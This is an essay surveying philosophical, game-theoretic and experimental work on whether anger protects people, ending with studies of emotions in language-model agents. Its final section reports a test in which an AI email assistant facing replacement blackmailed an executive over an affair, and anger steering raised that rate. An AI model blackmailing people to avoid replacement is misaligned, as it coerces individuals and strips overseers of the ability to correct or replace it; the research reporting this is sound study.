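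Other philosophers deny that payback is essential to anger. Srinivasan suggests that someone whose friend has betrayed her may want the friend to understand the pain she has caused. Understanding it would make the friend suffer, but the victim wouldn't be satisfied if the friend suffered in some other way, such as by breaking a leg. Bommarito gives the example of a woman whose husband drives too fast and who is angry with him because she wants him to be safe. He also cites a study of American men and women by James Averill. When they got angry, 82% felt an impulse to verbal aggression and 40% to physical aggression, while in 59% of cases they wanted to talk things over with the person who had angered them. Many angry people therefore want something other than payback, although an urge to say something cutting may be a mild form of payback.

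Transition-anger is meant to protect, since its purpose is to look for ways to make things better, but it is weak as a deterrent. Frank's hot-headed farmer protects his wheat because he would sue even at a loss, which a farmer who had given up on payback wouldn't do.

Nussbaum answers that people can pretend to be angry. Porter (2018), in *A Defense of the Moral Praiseworthiness of Anger*, recounts Nussbaum's example of a hair stylist who opened a badly organised cabinet, and bottles fell out. Nussbaum was startled but not upset. She still acted politely outraged, because the next customer might get hurt. This was probably enough in a hair salon, where nobody had a reason to test whether she meant it. A mechanic with 320 at stake has a reason to test whether a customer's anger is real, and Jang and Bottom's buyers got no better terms by acting angry.

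### Anger that fits but backfires

In 1965, the novelist James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley debated at Cambridge whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Baldwin described generations of unpaid labour and violence. Buckley agreed that the situation was terrible, but warned that if it came to a confrontation, white Americans would fight. Srinivasan uses the term "counterproductivity critique" for this kind of argument, that victims should not get angry because anger will only make things worse for them.

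She grants, for the sake of argument, that it usually will, but argues that anger can still be apt. Anger is apt only if there is a real moral violation, the angry person knows about it and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion. Suppose an unfaithful lover says, "You shouldn't get angry, because it will just make me cheat more." Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't answer the complaint, and it gives the betrayed partner something new to be angry about.

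Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knows that a piece of music is beautiful but feels nothing when she hears it is missing something. Srinivasan thinks the same is true of someone who does everything morality requires but is unmoved by injustice. Victims whose anger would hurt them therefore have to choose between appreciating how bad their situation is and trying to improve it. She calls this forced choice an affective injustice, which they suffer on top of the original one.

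Srinivasan is discussing cases in which anger doesn't protect people, so none of this supports the idea that it does. She rejects the inference from "anger will harm her" to "she shouldn't be angry". Pettigrove would also reject the opposite inference, that anger is fitting because it is useful. He points out that deterring future offenders is the wrong kind of reason for calling anger fitting. He compares this to the situation of a couple whose parents have arranged their marriage. They would be happier if they loved each other, but until they meet, neither has any reason to think the other lovable. Anger may likewise be useful without being the right response to what happened.

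Hildebrand and Jackson (2025), in *Reframing Affective Injustice*, think victims can often avoid the choice, because a person can feel anger without acting on it, such as by writing a polite letter while furious. They also doubt that anyone can say how much anger is apt, since one self-respecting person may answer a mean remark by shouting and another by staying silent. They conclude that people have a right to express anger within moral limits, but that it is probably still better for them to train themselves out of anger.

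Srinivasan thinks anger is more closely tied to its usual expressions than this suggests. If so, someone who never shows her anger has given up part of the anger itself, along with some of whatever protection it offered. Hidden anger might keep her from backing down, but it can't deter the mechanic.

### When not seeing the danger helps

*The Red Mist* (Lepoutre, 2023, *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*) argues that it can be valuable for anger to blind people to risk, an effect critics have complained about since Seneca. One example is the writer Soraya Chemaly, who usually froze when men harassed her. But when a man grabbed her arm when she was 14, she punched him in the windpipe in what she called "blinding visceral rage". Another is Frederick Douglass, who fought back against the slave-breaker Edward Covey while still enslaved. Douglass wrote that he had acted "heedless of consequences"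 and that the fight revived his crushed self-respect.

In Lepoutre's argument, the risks of resisting an injustice help to keep it going. A woman who resists a harasser may face violence, so she has a reason to say nothing, and people who submit to mistreatment in silence can lose respect for themselves. The danger is also an insult, because it implies that she isn't entitled to object. Anger makes the danger less noticeable, so she is more likely to resist and is spared some of the insult.

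The argument doesn't cover every kind of rage. A white supremacist may be too angry to think about the prison sentence for a hate crime, but Lepoutre points out that the risk of prison upholds justice and expresses no contempt for him. Lepoutre also accepts that people can keep their self-respect without anger, perhaps because they have unusually strong support from others or an extraordinary capacity for self-sacrifice. Hope might help too, but it is reasonable only when success is possible, whereas Douglass would have been right to be angry even if he had had no chance against Covey.

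So anger protects self-respect, but it may make a person less physically safe. Lepoutre acknowledges that lashing out can provoke a violent backlash. His two main witnesses survived to write about what they did, and people whose resistance ended badly are less likely to have left memoirs.

It is also unclear whether blindness to risk helped. "Heedless of consequences" could mean that Douglass didn't notice the danger, or that he knew about it and no longer cared. The Zimbabweans who became more willing to protest after learning of repression also thought further repression was more likely. If anger can make people brave while they still see the danger clearly, they would keep the benefit Lepoutre describes and be less likely to get hurt by accident.

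### The Buddhist case for patience

Śāntideva, an eighth-century Buddhist philosopher, wrote a guide to becoming a bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of everyone. On one interpretation, which Thomason takes from Bommarito, he held that being angry with a wrongdoer makes no more sense than being angry with a storm that damages your house, because both the wrongdoer's act and the storm result from earlier causes and conditions. Śāntideva also taught that the self is an illusion, so an insult to it matters less than it seems.

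Patience in this sense is compatible with disapproval. The critics Thomason is answering point out that a bodhisattva still identifies wrongs and opposes them in other people. But there is a tension in Śāntideva's argument, because it likens people who do harm to natural forces such as storms, yet he gives advice to readers who can presumably decide whether to follow it.

Not all Buddhists reject anger. Tantric Buddhism aims to transform it, and Bommarito mentions deities who take on terrifying forms out of compassion, to destroy ignorance. He also rejects the common Buddhist and Stoic argument that anger is bad because it is unpleasant. Guilt over a broken promise is also unpleasant, but it reflects well on the person who feels it.

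People can protect themselves without anger, as they do when they take shelter from a storm. If a confused patient hits a nurse, she can step back, call a colleague and move anything he might throw, without resenting him. She has taken something like Strawson's objective stance, and it probably keeps her safer than resentment would.

A mechanic, unlike a storm, can see how a customer reacts. If she accepts being overcharged as she would accept bad weather, he may notice and do it again. Patience should therefore work best against people who can't help what they do, or who wouldn't change their behaviour anyway. Against someone looking for an easy target, a patient person also needs a way to stop them from gaining by mistreating her.

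### Anger with no natural end

Callard argues in *Anger Management* that angry and calm people each see only one side of justice. The more an angry person attends to the wrong done to her, the less she notices the wrong she is about to do in return. A calm person sees the danger of revenge but not the full gravity of the offence.

In a debate in Boston Review, Callard also argued that anyone who has a reason to be angry has "a reason to be angry forever", because an apology or a refund can't change the fact that the offence happened. She concluded that victims can't stay morally clean, because they either feel vengeful anger that never ends or go along with what was done to them.

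Anger that never ended would protect people poorly. If the mechanic apologises and gives back the 320 but the customer stays just as angry, he has gained nothing by making amends and has less reason to do so next time. Sell and colleagues point out that a sincere apology usually ends anger. This doesn't refute Callard's claim, which is about reasons for anger. The customer may calm down even though her reason for anger remains.

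Bloom, in *Choosing Violence*, objects that anger is a motive as well as a way of acknowledging the past, and a motive can lose its purpose even though the past stays the same. For example, a customer who wanted her money back has less reason to stay angry once she has it. Herman, in *What's Past Is Prologue*, worries that someone who stays angry forever lets a bad world control her, because it always gives her a reason to respond in kind.

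Psychologists who replied to Callard raised a more practical concern, that people may tire of being outraged and then fail to press their demand for justice. They say this needs more research, but if they are right, the usual problem with relying on anger is that it runs out too soon, a problem Seneca described.

### What experiments could settle

Researchers could test Seneca's claim that a reasoned decision outlasts anger by giving people a justified complaint that takes six weeks of tedious forms to pursue. They could make some people angry about it, have others calmly write down why it is worth pursuing, and count how many in each group are still filling in forms at the end. This would be better evidence than most bargaining experiments provide, because those measure decisions made within minutes.

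Researchers could also show padded and honest bills to people who rarely get angry, to see whether they miss more of the padded ones than other people do. They could test how much angry people want payback by letting them choose between having the offender fined and having him listen to an account of the harm. To check whether anger emboldens people by making danger seem less likely, they could measure both how likely people think a bad outcome is and how much risk they will accept.

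None of this would show whether anger is fitting. Suppose researchers found a woman who hadn't been angry in 20 years but had spotted every padded bill and never paid one. She would be a good counterexample to the idea that calm people can't defend themselves. Even if Seneca and Srinivasan agreed on everything she had ever done, Seneca would say that she lacked nothing, and Srinivasan could reply that she was missing a proper appreciation of injustice.

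Experiments also can't determine how much danger a person should accept to keep her self-respect. Lepoutre's argument depends on the answer whenever fighting back is likely to fail. Researchers could tell a girl in Chemaly's position how often men hit back, but she would still have to decide whether standing up for herself was worth the risk.

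## Can a rule or policy do the work of anger?

Seneca thought a calm person could rely on a decision she had reasoned out. But her decision deters others only if they expect her to stick to it even when she would lose less by giving in. Suppose the customer tells every garage beforehand that if the mechanic adds anything to the quoted price, she will go without her car and contest the bill. As before, contesting it costs her 400 and giving in costs 320. Suppose every mechanic would add the 320 if she said nothing, but eight in ten would not if they believed her threat. She then loses 400 two times in ten, which averages 80 per repair instead of 320.

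So she has a good reason to adopt the policy. But once a mechanic has ignored it, she is still better off giving in, and any mechanic can work that out. Anger might make her refuse anyway, but an agent without emotions needs some other reason to refuse.

### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a much worse version of this problem. A country believes that only a sincere threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack, because its enemy would probably detect a bluff. Its leader knows that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and would be wrong. Kavka argued that she should still form the intention to retaliate, because doing so would very likely prevent a catastrophe.

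But a rational and morally good leader can't form this intention, because she believes she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. She can pledge to retaliate, but then she is only trying to intend it. A vengeful leader can form the intention, because she wants to punish the attackers however much that harms others. Kavka concluded that a good leader might be morally right to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education, until she cared more about revenge than about innocent lives, and that a leader who was already vengeful might be wrong to reform.

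She could also hand the decision to someone eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka thought of a person's altered future self as another such agent. Losing one's temper is a little like handing the decision to such a person, though few people plan it.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent needs none of these tricks. MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* that Gauthier's 1984 argument starts from cases where intending an act serves a person's aims but doing it does not. Gauthier thought that if the intention is rational, so is acting on it. On this view, the customer should refuse to pay because refusing is part of the best plan she could have adopted.

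The standard objection comes from David Lewis, who agreed with most of Gauthier's paper but not with this step. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he pointed out that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Lewis also thought a person can't create an intention just by muttering "I shall". She needs a desire that will move her to act when the time comes. If he is right, a customer with a policy still needs something that will make her refuse, though it could be pride or a dislike of going back on her word rather than anger.

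Gauthier later gave up part of his view. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) compares threats with promises, using two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. Suppose one of them gets 8 if they help each other and 5 if he harvests alone, but could get 10 by accepting help and giving none in return. If he keeps his promise to help, he gets 8, which is still more than the 5 he would have got without promising. But someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier therefore concluded that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational, even if making it was sensible.

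Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a policy, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Similarly, a fleet manager with ten repairs a year would lose 3,200 to padded bills without the customer's policy and 800 with it. When she contests a bill, she pays 80 more than if she gave in, but she still comes out far ahead over the year. The exception doesn't cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose more if they failed than the whole policy could gain.

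Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects to treating a disposition's past benefits as a reason to act on it now. Two people are stranded on an island, and one tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and this once saves his life. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the victim would soon be free if he handed it over. But ignoring threats has done him more good than harm, so on Gauthier's view he should refuse and die. Parfit thought this was absurd, and held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

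Parfit seems right about what is rational at the last moment. But a mechanic deciding whether to pad a bill only needs to know what the customer will do. A policy can therefore protect any agent that reliably sticks to it, whether or not doing so is rational. Kavka's machine is reliable in this way, but a thoughtful person might talk herself out of her policy at the counter, especially if, like the tourist, she will never need the garage again.

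### Refusing just often enough

An agent that can stick to any policy still has to choose one. If a responder in the ultimatum game accepts every offer, proposers who know this will offer her very little. If she refuses everything below half, she loses good deals with people who honestly disagree with her about what half is. For example, if she thinks half is 5 and the proposer offers 4.99 because he thinks that is half, they both get nothing.

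Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, suggested a way around this in the LessWrong post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). An agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. Suppose the agent thinks a fair deal would give each side 12, and each gets 8 without a deal. She can accept 10 for herself and 11 for the other side. But she should refuse 11 for herself and 13 for the other side, even though it gives her more, because accepting would reward the other side for insisting on its own idea of fairness.

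In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies this idea to single offers by having the responder accept low ones only some of the time. Suppose the sum is 10, the fair share is 5, and the proposer tries to keep 8. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 8*p*, which is less than 5 when *p* is below 0.625. The responder could therefore roll a ten-sided die and accept on 1 to 6. The proposer would then expect 4.8 (0.6 × 8), less than the 5 he would have got by being fair, and the responder would expect 1.2 (0.6 × 2).

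If he tries to keep only 6, the limit rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. She can accept with probability 0.82, which gives him 4.92 and her 3.28 on average.

| Proposer keeps | Acceptance must be below | She accepts with probability | He expects | She expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 4.92 | 3.28 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 4.83 | 2.07 | 3.10 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
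| 9 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 4.77 | 0.53 | 4.70 |

With this rule, the two lose much less when they honestly disagree about what is fair. A proposer who sincerely believes he deserves 6 still gets a deal 82% of the time, so they lose 1.8 on average. If she refused everything below 5, they would lose all 10. She also doesn't have to judge whether he is sincere, because he gains nothing by trying to keep more than 5 either way.

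But the original puzzle remains when the die comes up 7 or higher, because she then has to turn down 2 and take nothing. Under causal decision theory, where a choice is judged only by what it will cause, she should ignore the die and accept. Yudkowsky prefers what he calls logical decision theory, in which an agent also considers how its way of responding affects what others offer it. This is close to Gauthier's original view, so Lewis could make the same objection. Yudkowsky says nobody has formally derived the fairness rule from such a theory.

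The rule also assumes that refusing leaves the proposer with nothing. The 2013 post warns that an agent must take the other side's alternatives into account. Suppose a mechanic who loses a deal can earn 2 from another job in the same time. If the customer accepts his demand for 8 with probability 0.6, he now expects 5.6 (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2), more than the 5 he would get from an even split. If she still thinks 5 each is fair, she has to accept less than half the time so that he expects less from demanding 8 than from demanding 5.

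Real people refuse far more often than the rule requires. In one set of results Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 27% of offers of 2, so such an offer earned the proposer only 2.16 on average. He suggests that refusing this often may make sense when some responders are pushovers. Suppose most people accept an offer of 3 with probability 0.7 and pushovers accept it with probability 0.9. The proposer then expects 4.9 from most people and 6.3 from pushovers. If more than one in 14 responders is a pushover, offering 3 to everyone pays better than offering 5. The others then have to refuse more often to make low offers unprofitable again.

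### Contracts, delegates and reputation

Most people who want to hold firm use more ordinary methods than rolling dice, and these often work by making it easier to refuse or harder to give in.

If a written quote bars the garage from charging for extra work without the customer's consent, and a court would quickly make the garage pay for her taxis, she loses little by refusing. Her threat is then believable, because she would prefer to carry it out. This works only where courts are fast and cheap, and the tourist may be home before the case begins.

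She could also sign a contract that requires her to give someone else, such as her brother, 100 if she ever pays more than a quote. Giving in would then cost her 420 and refusing would cost 400, so she should refuse. But if the mechanic demands more anyway, she and her brother would both gain if she paid him 50 to cancel the contract. That would reduce the cost of giving in to 370, and he would get 50 instead of nothing. A mechanic who expects this can ignore the contract, so it should be with someone who won't renegotiate.

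A delegate with no authority to concede solves some of these problems. If a company gives its drivers payment cards with a limit of 200, the mechanic can shout at a driver or make him feel guilty, but the driver still can't pay 520. The limit protects him even if he is timid or easily fooled. It also stops him from paying for a repair the van needs, so he will probably have to phone the manager. If she can raise the limit over the phone, the mechanic will bargain with her instead. A garage can do the same by leaving a cashier at the counter who has no authority to change a bill.

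Reputation can make a policy believable when an agent deals with the same people again or when those people talk to each other. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes this as making it public that one follows a particular procedure, such as refusing an offer of 4 with 17% probability. A reputation this exact would be hard to build, since others would have to see dozens of responses to tell 17% from 30%. A simple rule such as "She always contests a padded bill" is much easier to learn. Reputation also matters less to people who are leaving, which is why the farmer in Gauthier's example is about to sell up and retire to Florida.

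### Comparing a policy with anger

People have to set a policy before the dispute, so they have to foresee what might go wrong. The customer's policy on quotes doesn't help if the mechanic keeps a valuable part from her old exhaust and sells it. If she notices, she may be angry at once, even if she had never considered that possibility. In cases she did foresee, a policy can be as fast as anger, because she has already decided what to do.

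Strangers can also see anger more easily than a policy, at least once the anger has started. They can't see her policy until she announces it, and anyone can claim to have one. But she can put it in writing or point to bills she has contested, whereas observers could barely tell from people's resting faces who would refuse a low offer.

It is less clear whether a policy or anger is harder to abandon. A person can drop a policy as soon as she expects to lose something by keeping it. But anger seems sensitive to losses too, judging by the players who rarely punished a grab when punishing was expensive. Anger may also fade before a slow complaint is resolved. A payment limit that only the head office can change probably outlasts both anger and most personal policies.

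Anger depends on intent, so honest mistakes don't provoke it, but this gives cheats a reason to fake one. Faking a mistake doesn't work against Yudkowsky's rule, which depends only on the terms, but following the rule sometimes means turning down people who meant well. The rule can still allow for what the other side was able to do. Responders accept offers of 2 far more often when they know that the proposer couldn't have offered more, and Yudkowsky thinks they are right to, because refusing wouldn't discourage greed.

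The clearest advantage of a policy is proportion, because a responder who follows the rule refuses just often enough to make greedy offers unprofitable. When offered 2, she earns 1.2 on average, while people who accept only 27% of the time earn 0.54. Their extra refusals may deter proposers who hope to get away with a low offer, but an angry responder doesn't calculate that effect and can as easily refuse too often as too rarely.

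A policy is no better than anger at resisting a false picture of what is fair. If a proposer persuades the responder that her fair share is 3, she will accept 3 every time, and he can keep 7 without any risk. Yudkowsky gives the example of a used car that is worth 5,000 to its owner and 8,000 to the only buyer in town. A price of 6,500 would divide the gain equally. But if the buyer convinces her that it is worth only 5,600 to him, 5,300 will look fair. At that price she gains 300 and he gains 2,700, even though she has followed her rule. To prevent this, she needs a way to check the facts, such as an independent valuation. Making the check part of her policy may help her remember to do it.

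### When both sides commit first

Policies can also go wrong when both sides have them. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes agents that look only at the future consequences of their choices. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to anyone who has credibly committed to standing firm. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, even if it hasn't had time to think. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

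Even purely defensive policies can conflict. In one of the post's examples, two artificial agents each commit to punishing bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they go to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives a simpler example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. The demands add up to 120%, so they can't both be met.

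Yudkowsky's rule is meant to remove the reason for racing. Suppose someone builds a robot that rejects any offer below 9 out of 10. He suggests offering it 9 at most 55% of the time, so that it earns no more than 4.95 on average and its designer would have done better to build one that accepts 5. He limits this to things that somebody designed. It makes no sense to turn down a harvest because the field has yielded an "unfair" amount of grain, since refusing won't make the field yield more.

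The rule works only if the robot's designer expects it. If he built the robot assuming that everyone would give in, the two sides get nothing at least 45% of the time, and it is too late for him to learn from that. If both sides have already committed to fixed demands, neither can use the rule. An agent could try to avoid this by keeping the right to revise its policy when it meets another committed agent, but others might then make extreme commitments in the hope that it will revise.

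People are partly protected from such disasters because they are bad at binding themselves. *The Commitment Races problem* mentions a toddler who used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents could wait because she would have to breathe eventually. An angry customer and an angry mechanic can both swear never to give in and still settle for 350 the next morning.

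## How do language-model agents behave when anger is added or turned down?

People can't switch their anger on and off, so researchers have had to provoke it with insults, hire actors to fake it or dampen it with sedatives. Anger is easier to vary in a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies now use these models as agents that can take actions such as making offers or sending emails.

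Researchers can make an agent angry by telling it to act angry or by steering it. To steer a model, they find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept such as anger, add it to the model's activity or subtract it, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Neither method shows that a model feels anything. An instruction is like a director telling an actor how to play a scene. Steering changes something inside the model, but Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), stress that their results don't imply any subjective experience. They say they found "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is patterned on human emotion and driven by an internal representation of it.

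*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) compared telling models to feel an emotion with steering them, using models that write out their reasoning before answering. The instructed models reasoned in a neutral tone about what the emotion should make them do, while the steered models reasoned in an emotional tone. An experiment that relies on instructions may therefore mostly measure what a model has learned about how angry people behave.

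### Buyers that refuse almost everything

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had language models haggle over 350 real products, from groceries to houses. One copy of a model played the buyer and another played the seller. They told each copy to be angry, afraid, sad, surprised or happy, or gave it no emotion, and tested all 36 buyer-seller pairings with five models.

| Buyer's emotion | Reached a deal | Ended in rejection | Ran out of turns | Average discount in completed deals |
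|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% |
| None | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% |

Angry buyers walked away from nearly every negotiation. They paid about full retail price in the few deals they made, but so few deals are weak evidence about prices.

Many of the refusals were correct. In half the negotiations, the buyer's budget was 80% of what the product had cost the seller, and the seller had orders not to sell below cost, so no deal was possible unless one side broke its rules. In the other half, the buyer could afford 20% more than the retail price. Even if angry buyers rejected every deal in the low-budget negotiations, their overall rejection rate of 87% means that they also rejected about 74% of the deals in the high-budget ones.

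Luca and colleagues report how often buyers went over budget for each model, but not for each emotion. The rates ranged from 0.35% of negotiations for GPT-4o-mini to 1.80% for DeepSeek-R1. Angry buyers bought something in only 0.39% of their negotiations, so they can't have overspent more often than that. This would protect a user who worries about overspending, but a program that rejected every offer would protect him even more.

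Angry buyers still closed only about 0.4% of deals when the researchers gave only the name of the emotion, so the instruction for angry agents to respond firmly and resist requests for discounts does not seem to explain the result. The models seem to have treated anger as a reason to leave, whereas a person who is angry about a price often still wants the product. The five models were old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may play an angry buyer more sensibly.

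Sellers conceded faster to angry buyers. They lowered their price by an average of 12.7% of the retail price per round, compared with 6.3% for buyers without an emotion and 4.5% for happy ones. This resembles experiments in which people conceded more to an angry opponent. But the averages seem to give most weight to the most expensive products, some of which cost millions of dollars. Angry buyers also left after about 6 turns, compared with about 11 for buyers without an emotion, and sellers may make their largest concessions early, which would raise the average for shorter negotiations.

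Angry buyers gained little from the concessions because they almost always left without accepting one. Human negotiators in the earlier experiments gained from anger because their negotiations eventually ended in a deal.

Anger hurt sellers less than it hurt buyers. Angry sellers made a deal in 5.95% of negotiations, compared with 12.3% for sellers without an emotion, but when they sold, they earned an average of 17.8% over cost, compared with 12.8%. If each product had cost the seller 100, total profit per hundred negotiations would have been roughly 106 for angry sellers and 157 for the others. Buyers' emotions may have affected the number of deals more because buyers had the final say on whether to accept.

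### Punishing whatever the price

An agent might also behave as if it were angry without anyone telling it to. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The splits ranged from an even 15–15 to 20–10 in the divider's favor.

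One study compared 1,017 people with four language models, running each model 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and personality scores of one participant. The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models punished a split of 16 to 14 nearly as readily as one of 20 to 10. The models were also less sensitive to the cost of punishing.

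Deterrence requires far less punishment than this. A divider who keeps 16 instead of 15 gains 1 point, so a 1 in 16 chance of losing everything cancels the gain. For a divider who keeps 20, a 1 in 4 chance is enough. An observer that punishes a 16-to-14 split nearly every time therefore destroys far more than it needs to, much like the ultimatum-game responders who refuse low offers too often.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models and the people how pleasant and how intense their feelings were after they saw each split. More negative answers went with more punishment. The models punished less when the researchers left out the question, so answering it seems to have made them punish more. This resembles the earlier finding that people punished unfairness more after writing about their feelings. However, answering also lets a model comment on the unfairness before it decides, and that alone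 might lead it to punish more.

The scales didn't distinguish anger from disgust, so these results concern negative emotion in general. The points were also worth nothing to the models. The two models that reasoned before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive than the other two to how many points punishing took, and the oldest, GPT-3.5, punished more as the number rose. Ignoring such losses would make a person's threats credible, but in these models it may just be a failure to weigh the numbers.

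### Refusals, gambles and stubbornness

The ultimatum game would be a good test of whether anger makes a model harder to exploit. Tak and colleagues used the game, but tested sadness and disgust instead of anger. Both emotions made most of the models refuse unfair offers more often, as they do in people. So even if anger has the same effect, it would not be unique to anger.

The models may also have been imitating published results. Tak and colleagues point out that the ultimatum game is so widely studied that the models' training text probably describes how emotions affect players. A model told to be sad could then refuse more offers because its training text described sad people doing so.

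Researchers have tested how anger affects agents' willingness to gamble. For example, an agent might choose between 20 dollars for certain and a 40% chance of 45 dollars, which is worth 18 dollars on average. Qwen3-4B, a small model whose internal workings anyone can inspect, gambled more when told to be angry, even when the gamble was worth less than the certain amount. Steering it toward anger had a smaller effect, and its choices still depended on the odds. Anger also led it to recommend harsher punishments for people whose negligence had hurt someone.

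One result suggests that steering a model toward anger may add other emotions too. Studies have found that angry people recommend less public assistance for people in financial trouble, but steering Qwen3-4B toward anger made it recommend more. Tak and colleagues suspect that the pattern they added mixes anger at a person with outrage on someone's behalf. Outrage might lead an agent to defend a mistreated customer without making it firmer about its own terms.

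Anger makes people feel certain, which can make them slow to reconsider. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models, using a card game with four decks. Two decks pay 100 dollars per card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay only 50 dollars per card but make money overall. To do well, a player has to learn from the penalties and switch to the lower-paying decks.

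The researchers had four small models write a short scene that would make someone angry, without naming the emotion, and kept the scene in the conversation during the game. On average, this made no reliable difference to how well the models played. But when GPT-oss-20b had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds, it was less likely to improve in the next 20 if it had written the angry scene. In one set-up, the angry scene made another model settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b settled later than usual.

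Ho and colleagues looked for these narrower effects after finding no general one, and they compared several models and designs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If the first effect is real, it would both help and hurt the agent. An agent that reacts less to penalties is harder to coerce, but it will also keep paying a bad garage for longer.

### Learning when to sound angry

An agent in *Deal Me Maybe* kept the same emotion throughout the negotiation. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to change its emotion as the negotiation went on. At each turn, one part of their system chooses among 28 options, including anger, fear and gratitude. The other learned to turn the chosen emotion into a bargaining message. An angry message can contain a credible refusal and a sensible counter-offer, or just an ultimatum that ends the talks.

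Each negotiation's score was the share of the possible gain that the agent secured, with a failure to agree counted as zero. In negotiations over debts, the agent trained with emotions averaged 72.2 out of 100, while a version trained in the same way but without the emotions scored 38.4. Without training, a large model scored 5.0 and a small one 8.8.

The emotions may matter less than this comparison suggests. After only the first stage of training in bargaining language, the version without emotions scored 55.0 and the version with them scored 69.8. This smaller gap could be chance, because there were only 20 test negotiations and the scores varied widely. Even an agent that expressed random emotions scored 40.6, well above the untrained models. Perhaps almost any emotion helped because it interrupted the models' habit of being polite and accommodating, which Long and colleagues consider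 a weakness in hostile bargaining.

Results in the other three settings were weaker. In negotiations over disaster rescue, the trained agent scored 30.0, below the untrained small model's 37.9. In the settings on scheduling surgery and students' sleep, it beat both untrained models, but by smaller margins. In the large-model comparison, random emotions scored slightly worse than no emotion in all three settings.

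The agent's score also depended on its opponent. The agent trained on debts scored 68.9 against two large models it hadn't trained with, but only 13.3 against a much smaller one. Emotional tactics may work only on an opponent that notices them. The study doesn't show what anger in particular contributed, because the agent could use all 28 options.

### Anger inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions that nobody had told the model to express. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with 171 different emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity across the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, which they could measure in other conversations or use to steer the model.

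Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a user who asked for help keeping young, lower-income people, especially heavy spenders, engaged with a product. The "angry" direction was active throughout the model's reasoning as it identified the request as harmful.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to detection, but it doesn't show that anger helped. The model may have recognised the harm before the angry activity began, much as reactance in people seems to follow the sense of being pushed. The direction can also reflect someone else's anger, since it was active when a user complained that a coworker had taken credit for their work. A better test would subtract the angry direction and count how many harmful requests the model then missed.

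Steering did change which activities the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They gave each activity a chess-style rating based on how often the model chose it. Adding the "hostile" direction while the model read an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average. If the model had chosen two activities equally often, a drop of this size in one activity's rating would mean choosing it about 15% of the time.

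A more hostile model should therefore be harder to recruit for fraud, but this average shows only a general reluctance, because the researchers steered half of all the activities, good and bad. To work as a safeguard, hostility would need to make the model more reluctant about fraud than about honest work.

They also tested how anger affects a model when the model itself makes the threats. The model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of this was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does this.

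Adding a moderate amount of anger raised the rate of blackmail. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair instead. This hurt the executive but destroyed the model's leverage, because he no longer had a secret to protect. Similarly, Frank's hot-headed farmer would deter nobody if he sued regardless of what his neighbour did. Extreme anger seems to have made the model punish the executive before he could give in.

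Anthropic also reports that steering the model toward calm lowered the blackmail rate, while subtracting calm produced some especially extreme responses. But making the model less nervous raised the rate, apparently because it hesitated less, so turning down an unpleasant emotion doesn't always make a model behave better. Adding desperation increased blackmail too, which suggests that anger was only one of several states that could do this. Adding calm may make a model less desperate as well as less angry, so it isn't the same as removing anger.

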